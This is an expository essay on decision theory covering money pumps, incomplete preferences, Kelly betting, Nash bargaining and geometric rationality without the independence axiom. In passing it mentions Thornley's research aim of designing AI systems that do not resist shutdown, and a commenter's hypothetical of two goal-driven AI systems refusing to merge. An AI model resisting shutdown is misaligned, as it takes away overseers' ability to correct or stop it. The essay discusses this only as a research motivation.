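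These theorems don't quite establish Wentworth's claim. A commenter on *Why Subagents* who had searched the economics literature found a proof that a market's utility function cannot take a certain restricted form, but no general proof that a market has no utility function. In the example, while Ann and Ben have equal wealth, they trade like one investor who keeps 50% in each stock, and that investor has a utility function. When Ann has two thirds of the wealth, they trade like an investor who keeps 60% in Apple. No single utility function over their combined holdings describes how they trade in both situations.

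### Whether the group's preferences have changed

The pizza committee's choices depend on its history, but its preferences don't change. Whenever it has a given topping, it responds to a given offer in the same way. The pair of investors, however, can own 100 shares of each stock on both Monday and Tuesday, yet accept an offer on Monday that they refuse on Tuesday. To an outsider, they look like one investor whose preference for Apple has grown stronger.

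The researcher Nate Soares disputes this description in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, which is based on a conversation between the two. He argues that a market's preferences are about who gets what, so "Ann gains an Apple share" and "Ben gains an Apple share" are different outcomes. The market's preferences seem to change only because the observer looks at totals. This is correct, but a detailed enough description can explain away almost any change of preference, including the stamp collector's daily reversals. And the terms offered to an outsider who trades with Ann and Ben still change.

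Wealth can move between members because they bet with each other. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows that groups whose members have different beliefs need shifts of this kind. It considers a policy that serves several people and is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for another, each judging by their own beliefs. Such a policy must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the policy has since observed. If Ann thinks a coin has a 2/3 chance of landing heads, Ben thinks 1/3, and they start with equal weights, a head doubles Ann's weight relative to Ben's and gives her two thirds of the total. In this example, that is also her share of the wealth. If they had the same beliefs, the weights would never move, as Critch's earlier *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*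 (2017) notes.

Both accept this arrangement in advance because each expects to gain from it. But *Servant of Many Masters* notes that it works only if they still honour the contract once the implicit bets are settled. After a run of heads, Ben may want to revoke the contract, as the middle-aged nobleman wanted to revoke his document.

An outsider can't make a sure profit from a single price shift without knowing beforehand how the coin will land, because the price of an Apple share rises from 1 to 1.5 Google shares on heads and falls to 0.67 on tails. This seems to be a case where a group's terms of trade change without making it exploitable.

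Repeated bets, however, can let an outsider pump the pair. If the coin is fair, Ann's share of the wealth will keep returning to 1/3 and 2/3, just as Demski's Bayesian keeps swinging between two false hypotheses. The outsider can buy an Apple share for 0.67 Google shares and later sell it back for 1.5, which costs the pair 0.83 Google shares each time. The proof about the pizza committee doesn't rule this out, because the loser of a bet ends up worse off despite having agreed to it. The pair could withstand this trader only if their weights settled down, as would happen if the coin favoured one person's predictions.

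The market is also only a partial model of how one person changes. When the smoker quits despite her cravings, we could say that a health-minded part of her has gained influence. Her later aversion to smoking is harder to explain this way, because the members of the market never change what they want.

### Contracts that fill the gaps

Soares's larger objection is that a group can be safe from money pumps and still pass up certain gains. Ann vetoes the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Ben vetoes the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Together the swaps would take them from mushroom to pepperoni, a change both want. Soares expects capable people to notice this and make a deal. Wentworth came to agree, and he and David Lorell worked out what such a deal could look like.

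Suppose there is a 1/4 chance that Ann and Ben will get a mushroom pizza and an offer to swap it for anchovy. Otherwise they will get an anchovy pizza and an offer to swap it for pepperoni. Without a contract, they refuse either offer. If both give up their vetoes, Ben is worse off, because they end up with anchovy too rarely. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. Ann gives up her veto, and when they sign the contract they draw lots, with a 1/3 chance that Ben gives up his.

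| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Ann's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Randomized contract | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 1.75 |

The randomized contract leaves the chance of anchovy at 3/4 and replaces the 1/4 chance of mushroom with a 1/4 chance of pepperoni, so both gain. After the draw, a single ranking describes what the pair will do, with either pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, or pepperoni and anchovy tied for first. Wentworth and Lorell argue that groups have a reason to keep signing such contracts until they act as utility maximizers. Their argument assumes the members agree about which offers are likely to come.

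Signing the contract changes the group's preferences in a way the group approved of under its earlier preferences. That makes it a better candidate for a rational change of preference than the nobleman's change, which his younger self opposed. But this method only adds rankings where there were none, so it would never lead Ann and Ben to prefer mushroom to pepperoni.

### The Caprice Rule

Thornley, who hopes to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that don't resist shutdown, denies that an agent needs to fill the gaps in its preferences to avoid such losses. He thinks the committee misses out because it judges each swap separately, and that an agent with the same preferences could avoid this by comparing whole sequences of trades.

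His Caprice Rule forbids a sequence if another available sequence leads to a result that is at least as good by all of the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. The agent may choose arbitrarily among the rest. Suppose it has a mushroom pizza and knows that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. It may not keep the mushroom, because pepperoni is better by both Ann's values and Ben's. So it makes the first swap, after which it may keep the anchovy or take the pepperoni. It still has no preference between them.

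An agent that chose arbitrarily at every step could also trade pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom, even though it prefers pepperoni to mushroom. To prevent this, *There are no coherence theorems* proposes a policy of never choosing an option that the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up pepperoni must refuse mushroom, which doesn't go against its preferences because it doesn't prefer mushroom to anchovy. Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

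Wentworth objected that agents usually don't know which offers are coming. Thornley replied that agents can treat an uncertain sequence of offers as a gamble. Suppose that after swapping mushroom for anchovy, the agent has only a 1/4 chance of being able to swap again for pepperoni. If it would make that second swap when possible, the first swap is worth 0.5 by Ann's values and 1.75 by Ben's. Keeping the mushroom is worth 1 by Ann's values and 0 by Ben's. Neither choice is better by both sets of values, so the agent can make either without choosing a dominated option.

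Philosophers still disagree about how to compare gambles when preferences are incomplete. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which the album, and the left box also gets a dollar. The left box offers the same chance of each prize as the right box, plus the dollar, which seems a good reason to prefer it. Yet someone who saw the contents might have no preference between the boxes, whichever way the coin landed. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that she should still prefer the left box before she looks.

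Thornley and his opponents agree that a committee that vetoes one swap at a time can miss gains. They disagree about whether an agent with incomplete preferences has to choose this way. Wentworth and Lorell assume in their model that it does, which implies that the agent can do better by completing its preferences. Thornley rejects this assumption. It is plausible for groups whose members can't plan together, but Thornley has the better case for a single agent that can plan ahead and remember what it has turned down.

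*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports him with theorems about a closely related rule. An agent that plans ahead by this rule avoids dominated plans, even under uncertainty. If it meets unforeseen options, some of the gaps in its preferences may close in practice, but the theorems limit how much this can happen. A commenter on the paper objected that the rule only moves the process to the start, because the agent picks a plan and then acts as if it had a complete ranking.

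The essay answers that picking a plan doesn't show that the agent preferred it to the other permissible plans. Its example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, although it has not come to prefer hay. A trader who saw only its choices couldn't distinguish it from a mule that had preferred hay all along. The trader couldn't exploit either mule, so a standard based on exploitation would treat them alike.

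## Geometric expectation: how bets and bargains shift weight between views

When Ann and Ben bet on a coin, each person's share of their combined wealth grows or shrinks in proportion to the probability that person gave the result. The same rule appears in statistics and gambling, and a similar one appears in bargaining theory. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) groups these methods because they all tend to maximize a geometric expectation, which multiplies values where the ordinary expectation adds them. If we think of a person's competing priorities as members of a group, we might use the same methods to decide how each priority's influence should change.

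### A weighted product

Suppose a gamble leaves someone with wealth x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂, and so on. Its geometric expectation is

G[X] = exp(E[ln X]) = x₁^p₁ · x₂^p₂ · …

A woman with $100 can toss a fair coin that leaves her with $180 on heads and $50 on tails. The ordinary expectation is $115, which favours the toss. The geometric expectation is √(180 · 50), or about $94.87, which favours keeping the $100.

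The geometric figure is a better guide to what will happen if she keeps risking all her money on these terms. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.8 and tails by 0.5, so one of each leaves her with 90% of what she had. If 50 of 100 tosses land heads, she ends up with 52 cents. Her expected wealth after 100 tosses is about $117 million, but almost all of that comes from very unlikely runs with far more heads than tails.

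A single outcome of zero makes the whole product zero, however improbable that outcome is. A bet with a 99.9% chance of turning $100 into $1 million and a 0.1% chance of losing everything has an ordinary expectation of $999,000 and a geometric expectation of $0. The same happens if the x's are benefits to different people and the p's are their weights. A plan that leaves anyone with nothing scores 0, even if that person's weight is tiny.

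The choice of zero therefore matters. Suppose a coin toss pays $1 or $100. The geometric expectation of the payment alone is $10. But someone who already has $1,000 ends up with $1,001 or $1,100, whose geometric expectation is $1,049.33, so the toss is worth about $49 to her. The ordinary expectation of the payment is $50.50 whatever she owns.

### Two bettors and the weather

Kelly betting means staking the fraction of one's wealth that maximizes the geometric expectation of wealth. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, work out what happens when everyone in a market bets this way. If a share costs m and the bettor gives the claim a higher probability p, she spends this fraction of her wealth on shares:

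(p − m)/(1 − m).

If p is below m, she spends the fraction (m − p)/m on shares in the opposite claim. Someone with $100 who gives heads a probability of 0.6 will bet $20 on heads at a price of 0.5. Garrabrant reaches the same figure by dividing the bettor's money between two possible future selves. The one who will see heads gets $60 and bets it on heads, and the one who will see tails gets $40 and bets it on tails. The $40 bet on tails cancels $40 of the bet on heads, leaving $20 on heads.

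Suppose Ann has 0.6 of the total wealth and gives rain a probability of 0.9 each day, while Ben has 0.4 and gives rain 0.5. Their orders match at the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.74. At that price, Ann spends 0.37 on "rain" and Ben spends 0.13 on "no rain".

| | Ann's wealth | Ben's wealth | Price of "rain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first day | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
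| After a wet first day | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| After a dry first day | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

If it rains, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by p/m, so Ann ends up with 0.6 · 0.9/0.74 = 0.73. Bayes' rule gives the same update. Someone who began with a probability of 0.6 that Ann's forecasts were right, and 0.4 that Ben's were, would move to 0.73 and 0.27 after seeing rain. The market price moves toward Ann's forecast although neither Ann nor Ben has changed their mind. The expected new price equals the current one, since the price would be 0.79 after rain and 0.59 after no rain, and these average 0.74 when weighted by today's chances of each.

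Bayes' rule can be written as a geometric maximization too. If an observation rules out every world outside a set X, the new probabilities Q are the ones that maximize

∏ Q(w)^P(w), taken over the worlds w in X, with the Q(w) adding up to 1.

Here P(w) is a world's old probability. Suppose three worlds have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an observation rules out the third. The product Q₁^0.5 · Q₂^0.3 is largest when Q₁ = 0.625 and Q₂ = 0.375, which keeps the first two worlds' original ratio of 5 to 3. Maximizing the ordinary weighted sum 0.5 · Q₁ + 0.3 · Q₂ would put all the probability on the first world.

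Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that the market does almost as well as its best bettor. They score forecasts by log loss, which adds up −ln of the probability given to each thing that happened. If L is the market's total loss and Lᵢ is the loss of a bettor who starts with a share wᵢ of the wealth, then

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

The proof is that the bettor's final wealth, wᵢ multiplied by exp(L − Lᵢ), can't exceed the total wealth of 1. Since Ben starts with 0.4, the market's loss can never exceed his by more than ln 2.5, or about 0.92, however many days pass and even if an adversary chooses the weather.

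Influence can also move more slowly when people bet less boldly, even if everyone can see who was right. A bettor who stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly amount behaves like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is λp + (1 − λ)m, where p is her own probability and m is the market's. In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 bettors with fixed beliefs each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount. Their wealth stayed more evenly spread than it would have under Bayes' rule, and the price followed recent results more than the full record.

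### Influence in the logical induction market

In Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction market, traders also gain influence by succeeding, but their influence doesn't follow Bayes' rule. They don't have to make predictions at all, whereas a Kelly bettor must state a probability, which the Kelly formula uses to set her stake.

Ann and Ben also settle up every evening, so each has a definite amount of wealth in the morning. A trader with open bets on unproved sentences has a different amount in each world that is still possible. Ann's bets grow automatically with her wealth. The Budgeter routine may cut a trader's orders but never enlarges them to reflect past success, so a trader programmed to buy one share a day will still buy one share a day after large winnings.

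The bound for Kelly bettors is explicit, but it compares the market only with the people betting in it. The logical induction criterion covers every efficiently computable trader, though it gives no useful limit on how long the market takes to learn.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a market meets the criterion relative to a theory, its prices conditional on a sentence ψ meet it relative to that theory with ψ added as an axiom. For example, one could get a market for Peano arithmetic by conditionalizing a market that assumes no axioms on the axioms of Peano arithmetic. A reasoner who accepts a new premise can therefore update on it by the ordinary formula and still satisfy the criterion.

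### Bargaining and exploring

Nash bargaining uses the geometric expectation to choose an option for several parties. If party i has weight wᵢ, gets utility Uᵢ(a) from option a, and would get dᵢ if there were no agreement, the parties choose the option that maximizes

∏ (Uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^wᵢ.

They consider only options that leave nobody worse off than no agreement, because two losses multiplied together would otherwise count as a gain.

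Suppose Ann and Ben spend their weekends together. Ann wants to hike and has a weight of 2/3, while Ben wants to visit museums and has a weight of 1/3. Each person's utility is the fraction of weekends spent on their preferred activity, and without an agreement they stay home and both get 0. If they hike on a fraction h of weekends and visit museums on the rest, the weighted product of their utilities, h^(2/3) · (1 − h)^(1/3), is largest when h is 2/3, whereas the weighted sum is largest when they hike every weekend.

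Multiplying Ben's utilities by 1,000 multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so the bargain doesn't require anyone to compare Ann's enjoyment with Ben's. Garrabrant connects two ideas of fairness by rescaling the utilities so that Ann and Ben each get 1 from the bargain. On that scale, the bargain maximizes both the weighted average, as a utilitarian would want, and the utility of whoever gets least, as an egalitarian would want.

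Thompson sampling is a method for acting while still learning which action is best. If P(h) is the current probability of hypothesis h, and aₕ is the action that h recommends, the agent chooses its probabilities π for the actions so as to maximize

∏ π(aₕ)^P(h).

The solution is to take each action with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best one. The same calculation gave Ann two thirds of the weekends, but here hypotheses replace people and probabilities replace time.

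Garrabrant's *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* (2022) explains why the method learns well. One of an agent's hypotheses might be correct except for predicting that wolves will eat the agent if it takes a certain action. If that hypothesis starts out probable enough, an agent that maximizes ordinary expected reward may never take the action and discover that there are no wolves. An agent that uses Thompson sampling will try the action from time to time. If the true hypothesis is among those it considers, the probability that it chooses the best action approaches 1. Demski's market for utility shares has a similar problem with untested advice.

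A commenter on the post pointed out a weakness. Suppose a suitcase has a six-digit lock, and each turn a player can either guess the combination, for a reward of 10 if right and 1 if wrong, or pass, for a reward of 9. A first guess is worth 1.000009 on average, so passing is better. But under every hypothesis about the combination, guessing that combination gives the highest reward, so Thompson sampling never passes. If we instead treat the combination as random within a single hypothesis, Thompson sampling passes.

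The result depends on which possibilities we average arithmetically before we multiply. Garrabrant calls the dividing line the AM-GM boundary, after the arithmetic and geometric means. If all the possibilities are in one arithmetic average, a single one with an enormous reward can control the decision. If they are split into clusters that are too small, the agent spreads its choices among the clusters and never maximizes anything. Garrabrant thinks the right boundary depends on context and gives no rule for drawing it. One reader suggested taking arithmetic averages only among parties who are willing to make sacrifices for each other.

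### From forecasts to values

A wet day is evidence for Ann's forecasts over Ben's, but no weather could show that hiking is better than visiting museums. If two parties differ only in their values, neither can gain influence by predicting more accurately. They can still trade influence, with each accepting less in some circumstances in return for more in others.

Suppose that half of all weekends are dry and that Ann and Ben now have equal weight. A hike is worth 3 to Ann on a dry weekend and 1 on a wet one. A museum visit is worth 1 to Ben on a dry weekend and 2 on a wet one. The table gives their total utility from one dry weekend and one wet one.

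| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Divide every weekend equally | 2 | 1.5 |
| Hike when dry, museum when wet | 3 | 2 |

Nash bargaining picks the second arrangement, and both are better off. Under their agreement, rain now shifts all the influence to Ben, even though it is not evidence of whose tastes are better.

Hiking and museums could also be two interests of one person, who follows an arrangement that serves both. Anyone who watched her only on dry weekends, and then only on wet ones, would wrongly think her priorities had reversed. This is a reasonable model of someone who puts her career first while a project is going well and her family first when it stalls. It also gives a reason to approve of the shift, which the price standard for changes of taste could not.

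However, the model only redistributes influence among values the person already has. A value with a weight of 0 has no effect on the product, so no bargain can increase its influence.

### Weights, zero points and boundaries

Starting weights matter more for values than for forecasts. If the best forecaster starts with 1% of the wealth, the market's total loss exceeds hers by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, so her small starting share has a limited effect. A value that starts with 1% of the weight never gets evidence in its favour, so it can gain influence in some circumstances only by giving up influence in others.

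The zero points are just as important. When Ann has a weight of 2/3 and the weather doesn't matter, the bargain gives her 67% of the weekends and Ben 33%. If Ben could spend a fifth of their weekends at museums even without an agreement, only what he got beyond that fifth would count as his gain, and the bargain would give Ann 53% and Ben 47%. Two people can often say what each would do alone, but it is hard to say how much hiking one person would do if her love of hiking and her love of museums failed to reach an agreement.

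With three or more parties, the result can also depend on who joins forces first. Suppose three people with equal weights can share 12 units if they all cooperate, and would get nothing alone. If they bargain directly, each gets 4. But suppose two of them first form a partnership that could produce 3 units for each of them without the third. If the partnership then bargains as a single party, using the product of its members' utilities as its score, those two get about 4.65 each and the third gets about 2.71. Grouping doesn't change the total bet under Kelly betting at a given price. For example, Ann and Ben together place the same net bet as one person with all their wealth and a belief of 0.74.

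The agreement about dry and wet weekends also depends on how we choose the parties. We assumed that Ben would happily trade a museum visit on a dry weekend for one on a wet weekend. But someone who wants to visit a museum this Saturday may not care how many they will visit on other days. Garrabrant argues that such local wishes should count as separate parties. If we split Ben's weight equally between his wishes on dry weekends and his wishes on wet ones, an agreement that gives him no dry weekends leaves one party with nothing and scores 0. The best agreement now gives Ann two thirds of each dry weekend and Ben the other third, while Ben still gets all the wet ones, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

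### Bargaining between guesses about one's values

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) applies bargaining to an agent that is unsure what it should value. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should keep to the policy that looked best before it had any information. The essay discusses an AI that is supposed to serve human values but does not know at first what they are.

In its example, humans value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and the machine will soon be able to observe which. Rainbows are worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and puppies are worth 90 if humans value puppies. In either case, humans care as much about what the machine would have done if they had valued the other as about what it actually does.

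| Policy | Value if humans want rainbows | Value if humans want puppies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make whichever humans want | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An updateless machine always makes rainbows, even after it learns that humans want puppies. Demski instead treats the choice of policy as a bargain between the two hypotheses. The zero point for each is what it would get from a machine that updates on its observations, which is 100 for rainbows and 90 for puppies. Always making rainbows would give the puppy hypothesis less than 90, so the bargain rules it out. In this example, neither hypothesis can gain without the other losing, so the machine can make what humans want. In other cases, it would choose the policy with the largest product of gains over the zero points.

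The reference entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026), which Demski last edited, lists this among attempts to let an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on evidence. The chosen policy still maximizes expected utility, but the bargain has in effect replaced the machine's original probabilities with different ones.

One commenter objected that if both hypotheses give both worlds equal weight, the machine should just make rainbows, since they are cheaper. Demski agreed that this would be right if what people want were best described as an even split between rainbows and puppies. But if people have true values and are merely unsure what they are, always making rainbows risks ignoring those values completely. His reply is convincing when there are facts about people's values that the machine can discover, because the case is then more like Ann and Ben's bet on the weather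 than their agreement about weekends.

The proposal also fails if two hypotheses about human values are exact opposites. Whatever helps one then hurts the other, so no acceptable policy gives both a gain. The product is therefore 0 for every acceptable policy, and the machine can't use it to distinguish a policy that would benefit all the other hypotheses from one that would benefit none. Demski suggests bargaining only within a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes the true human values, but he doesn't say how to choose its members.

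## Geometric rationality without the independence axiom

An agent that bargains between several sets of values will sometimes prefer tossing a coin for two prizes to having either one for certain. An agent that maximizes expected utility never does, because a coin toss is worth the average of its prizes and so can't be worth more than both. Garrabrant (2022) accepts this conflict and drops the independence axiom, which says that mixing the same third option into two lotteries must not change how an agent ranks them.

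### Two averages in a fixed order

His definition uses a probability distribution P over utility functions, each of which gives every outcome a number between 0 and 1. An agent is geometrically rational if, for some such P, it likes lottery M at least as much as lottery L exactly when

G_P[E_M[U]] ≥ G_P[E_L[U]].

Here E_M[U] is the ordinary expected utility of M according to the utility function U, and G_P is the geometric expectation over utility functions. With finitely many functions U₁, …, Uₖ and weights w₁, …, wₖ, the agent gives each lottery the score

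V(L) = E_L[U₁]^w₁ · … · E_L[Uₖ]^wₖ

and prefers the lottery with the higher score.

Geometric rationality is a strictly weaker requirement than expected utility theory. If one utility function has all the weight, the score is expected utility, so every expected utility maximizer with a bounded utility function is geometrically rational once we rescale its utilities to lie between 0 and 1. But some geometrically rational agents don't maximize expected utility. Suppose one function gives tea 1 and coffee 0, the other does the reverse, and they have equal weights. Getting either drink for certain scores 0, but a fair coin toss between them scores √(0.5 · 0.5) = 0.5. An expected utility maximizer would never strictly prefer a coin toss to each of its outcomes.

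With finitely many utility functions, the agent still satisfies the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Its preferences are complete and transitive because every lottery has a numerical score, and they are continuous because the score changes continuously with the lottery's probabilities.

A reader asked why the definition needs two kinds of average instead of just a geometric expectation over the outcomes. Using only the geometric expectation would mean maximizing the expected value of ln U. An agent that does this satisfies independence, because it maximizes expected utility with ln U as its utility function. Another reader asked how the definition fits Kelly betting, and Garrabrant replied that it is more about Nash bargaining, since a logarithmic utility function can already describe Kelly betting. He doesn't consider the definition good enough for general use and offers it only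 for the argument about independence.

### Atlanta, Boston and California

In his example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are choosing where to buy a house and spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. Bob may also get a job offer in California. He would like living there much better than in either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They think there is an 80% chance that the offer will come next week.

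Garrabrant gives no utilities, so the numbers below are illustrative. The couple have equal weights, which means we can compare products directly.

| | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Boston | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| California | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

If California weren't possible, they would choose Boston over Atlanta. But they have to choose a fallback in case the offer doesn't come. With Atlanta as the fallback, Bob's expected utility is 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.84 and Alice's is 0.8 · 0.3 + 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.36.

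| | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.3024 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.2880 |

Atlanta now wins. This violates independence, because the only change is that both options now include the same 80% chance of California. The ranking reverses because a product depends on proportional changes in its factors. Without California, moving from Boston to Atlanta cuts Bob's utility by three quarters and doubles Alice's. With an 80% chance of California, switching the fallback from Boston to Atlanta cuts Bob's expected utility by only an eighth and raises Alice's by a fifth. For these utilities, Atlanta is the better fallback whenever the chance of California is above one half.

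The reversal also depends on where we put the zero of each scale. If we add 0.2 to all of Alice's utilities, the couple prefer Boston as the fallback however likely California is. Such a shift would not change an expected utility maximizer's choices.

### A penny to switch

Suppose the couple have reserved a house in Boston in case California falls through. For a penny, a dealer offers to exchange the reservation for one in Atlanta, and they accept because they prefer Atlanta as the fallback. A week later, the job offer hasn't come, and the dealer offers to swap the reservation back for another penny.

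A couple who re-optimize at this point compare only the two cities still available. Boston's 0.24 is higher than Atlanta's 0.12, so they pay. An updateless couple compare whole policies as they looked before the news. The best policy was "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta", so they refuse to pay.

| | The offer comes | The offer doesn't come |
|---|---|---|
| Couple who never trade | California, nothing paid | Boston, nothing paid |
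| Couple who re-optimize | California, 1 cent paid | Boston, 2 cents paid |
| Updateless couple | California, 1 cent paid | Atlanta, 1 cent paid |

The couple who re-optimize end up where they would have been anyway, but with less money, whether or not Bob gets the job. They could avoid this by foreseeing the second swap and refusing the first, but then they would keep the Boston fallback, which they like less. The updateless couple pay one cent for a policy they prefer, and the dealer can't sell them a swap back. Garrabrant's explanation is that Bob got so much of what he wanted in the possible worlds where the offer came that he can accept a loss in this one.

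Hearing about the California job changes neither the utilities in the example nor the policy the couple follows, but to an outsider it seems to have changed their taste in cities. If they had never heard of the job, they would have paid a penny to move from Atlanta to Boston, and now they won't.

*Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a reader's reconstruction of the theory, points out that this defence requires the agent to keep track of the policy it is carrying out rather than treat each decision in isolation. If Alice and Bob forgot about California, they would look at the two remaining cities and choose Boston.

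The same applies when the couple draw lots. If they had only Atlanta and Boston to choose from, their best option would be a draw with a one-in-six chance of Atlanta, which gives Bob 0.7 and Alice 0.35, for a product of 0.245. A couple who re-optimize would rather draw again if they drew Atlanta. One commenter objected that nobody can sensibly randomize their own actions, because acting on the old odds after seeing the result means refusing to update. The updateless couple deliberately refuse to update in this way.

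### Caring about worlds that didn't happen

*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that argues for dropping the axiom, sets out a theorem by Peter Hammond that shows what an agent gives up by doing so. Hammond proved in 1988 that an agent must satisfy independence if it has two properties:

- Dynamic consistency: it carries out the plans it makes.
- Consequentialism: its choice at any point depends only on what can still happen from there.

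The couple who re-optimize lack the first property, and the dealer profits from their change of plan. The updateless couple lack the second property. Independence is therefore enough to protect an agent from this pump, but it isn't the only protection.

The usual argument for caring about a job that Bob didn't get is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $50. If it lands heads, he gives you $1 million, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once you have seen tails, paying gets you nothing. But a policy of paying is worth 0.5 · $1,000,000 − 0.5 · $50 = $499,975 on average, so anyone who could choose a policy beforehand would choose to pay.

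In a 2022 comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes, Garrabrant says that every argument he knows for expected utility assumes that an agent stops caring about the worlds its observations have ruled out. An agent that pays the predictor still cares about those worlds. He concludes that a rational agent may have a utility function but need not have one. An agent that has one can still pay the $50, by maximizing its expected money over policies. Updatelessness removes an argument for independence but gives no reason to violate it, whereas in the couple's case fairness is the reason to violate it.

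McClennen's resolute chooser also sticks to an earlier plan. Thornley, commenting on the same essay, recalled Gustafsson's dilemma for such agents. Either the agent acts against its preferences when the time comes, which seems irrational, or it has changed its preferences to suit the plan and so is no longer acting on the ones it set out to defend. The essay's answer is that some agents have preferences about whole courses of action, and these never change. Alice and Bob can say the same, since they preferred the Atlanta policy before the news and still do. This answer is consistent, but it assumes that the couple's real preferences concern policies, and a dealer who sees only their choice between two cities can't check this.

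### The lost job as part of the outcome

A simpler response is to keep independence and describe the outcomes more fully. One commenter suggested a single utility function for the couple that depends on whether the job offer came. "Atlanta after losing California" can then rank above "Boston after losing California", while plain Boston ranks above plain Atlanta. Another commenter thought the real choice was between Atlanta with Alice content and Boston with Alice upset over a broken promise.

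This works well when the added detail is something people care about. In the Allais paradox, the best-known violation of independence, most people prefer a certain million to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Thornley attributes this to people being more disappointed to get nothing when the chance of it was only 1%. Getting nothing and being bitterly disappointed is a different outcome from just getting nothing, so these people need not be violating independence.

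This treatment is harder to apply to Alice and Bob, because adding that the offer fell through isn't enough. They choose Atlanta as the fallback when the offer's chance is 80%, but they would have chosen Boston if it had been 40%. The description would therefore have to include the odds they once gave the offer, even if neither of them felt any disappointment. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that if one may add any such detail, no pattern of choices can violate the axiom. The stamp collector could excuse her daily reversals in the same way.

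### Sums, side payments and coin tosses

Another commenter appealed to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s. It says that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group and all its members satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. With equal weights, Alice and Bob would choose Boston over Atlanta by 1.1 to 0.8 without California, and by 1.26 to 1.20 with it. The commenter concluded that only a weighted sum should be called a group's preferences, and that the geometric rule is a procedure for making decisions.

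The theorem can't show that a group should satisfy independence, because it assumes that the group does. Garrabrant also asked why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't. He thinks a person can reasonably treat their own conflicting wishes the way the couple treat theirs.

The members of a group may also never agree to maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. One commenter gave the example of two AI systems, one that wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips and one that wants at least 60% turned into staples. If they merged into a system that maximized the sum of their utilities, it would put everything into whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed. The system with the other goal would therefore refuse to merge, although it might accept a nearly even chance of its goal being chosen. A second commenter proposed that they first toss a trusted coin and then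 build a system that maximizes the winner's utility. That system would satisfy independence, but the pair's preference for the coin toss over either certain result already violates independence.

The next objection is that, even given their aims, the couple have missed a better deal. Suppose they can transfer utility between them at a one-to-one rate. If California falls through, they could move to Boston and Bob could compensate Alice with something worth 0.4 to each of them. He would have 0.4 instead of the 0.2 he gets in Atlanta, and she would have 0.7 instead of 0.6. Before the news, Bob's expected utility would be 0.88 instead of 0.84, and Alice's would be 0.38 instead of 0.36. Garrabrant agrees that a couple who can make such transfers at a fixed rate should maximize the sum of their utilities. He chose a decision as large as where to live because full compensation might then be impossible.

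That answer is reasonable for two people and a house, but weaker for the single person in *Respecting your Local Preferences* who is torn between saving the world and playing a video game. That person can often make up for favoring one wish by spending a free evening on the other.

### When everyone expects less

Moral philosophers study a rule with the same structure. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The ex-ante version applies a function that rises ever more slowly to each person's expected well-being, then adds up the results. If the function is the logarithm, the sum is the logarithm of a product of expectations, so the rule is the same as the couple's with equal weights.

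Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, shows that people who follow this view can make a series of choices that lowers everyone's expected welfare. In his example, a fair coin is tossed, and the group then either gives Alice and Bob equal shares or favours one of them, Alice after heads and Bob after tails. Suppose an equal division gives each of them 0.5, and an unequal one gives 0.85 to the favoured person and 0.25 to the other. Once the coin has landed, the group chooses the equal division because the product of the two shares is higher, 0.25 compared with 0.2125. Before the toss, however, a plan to favour whoever the coin selects gives each of them an expected 0.55, compared with 0.5 under equal division.

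| Plan | Alice's expectation | Bob's expectation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares after either result | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
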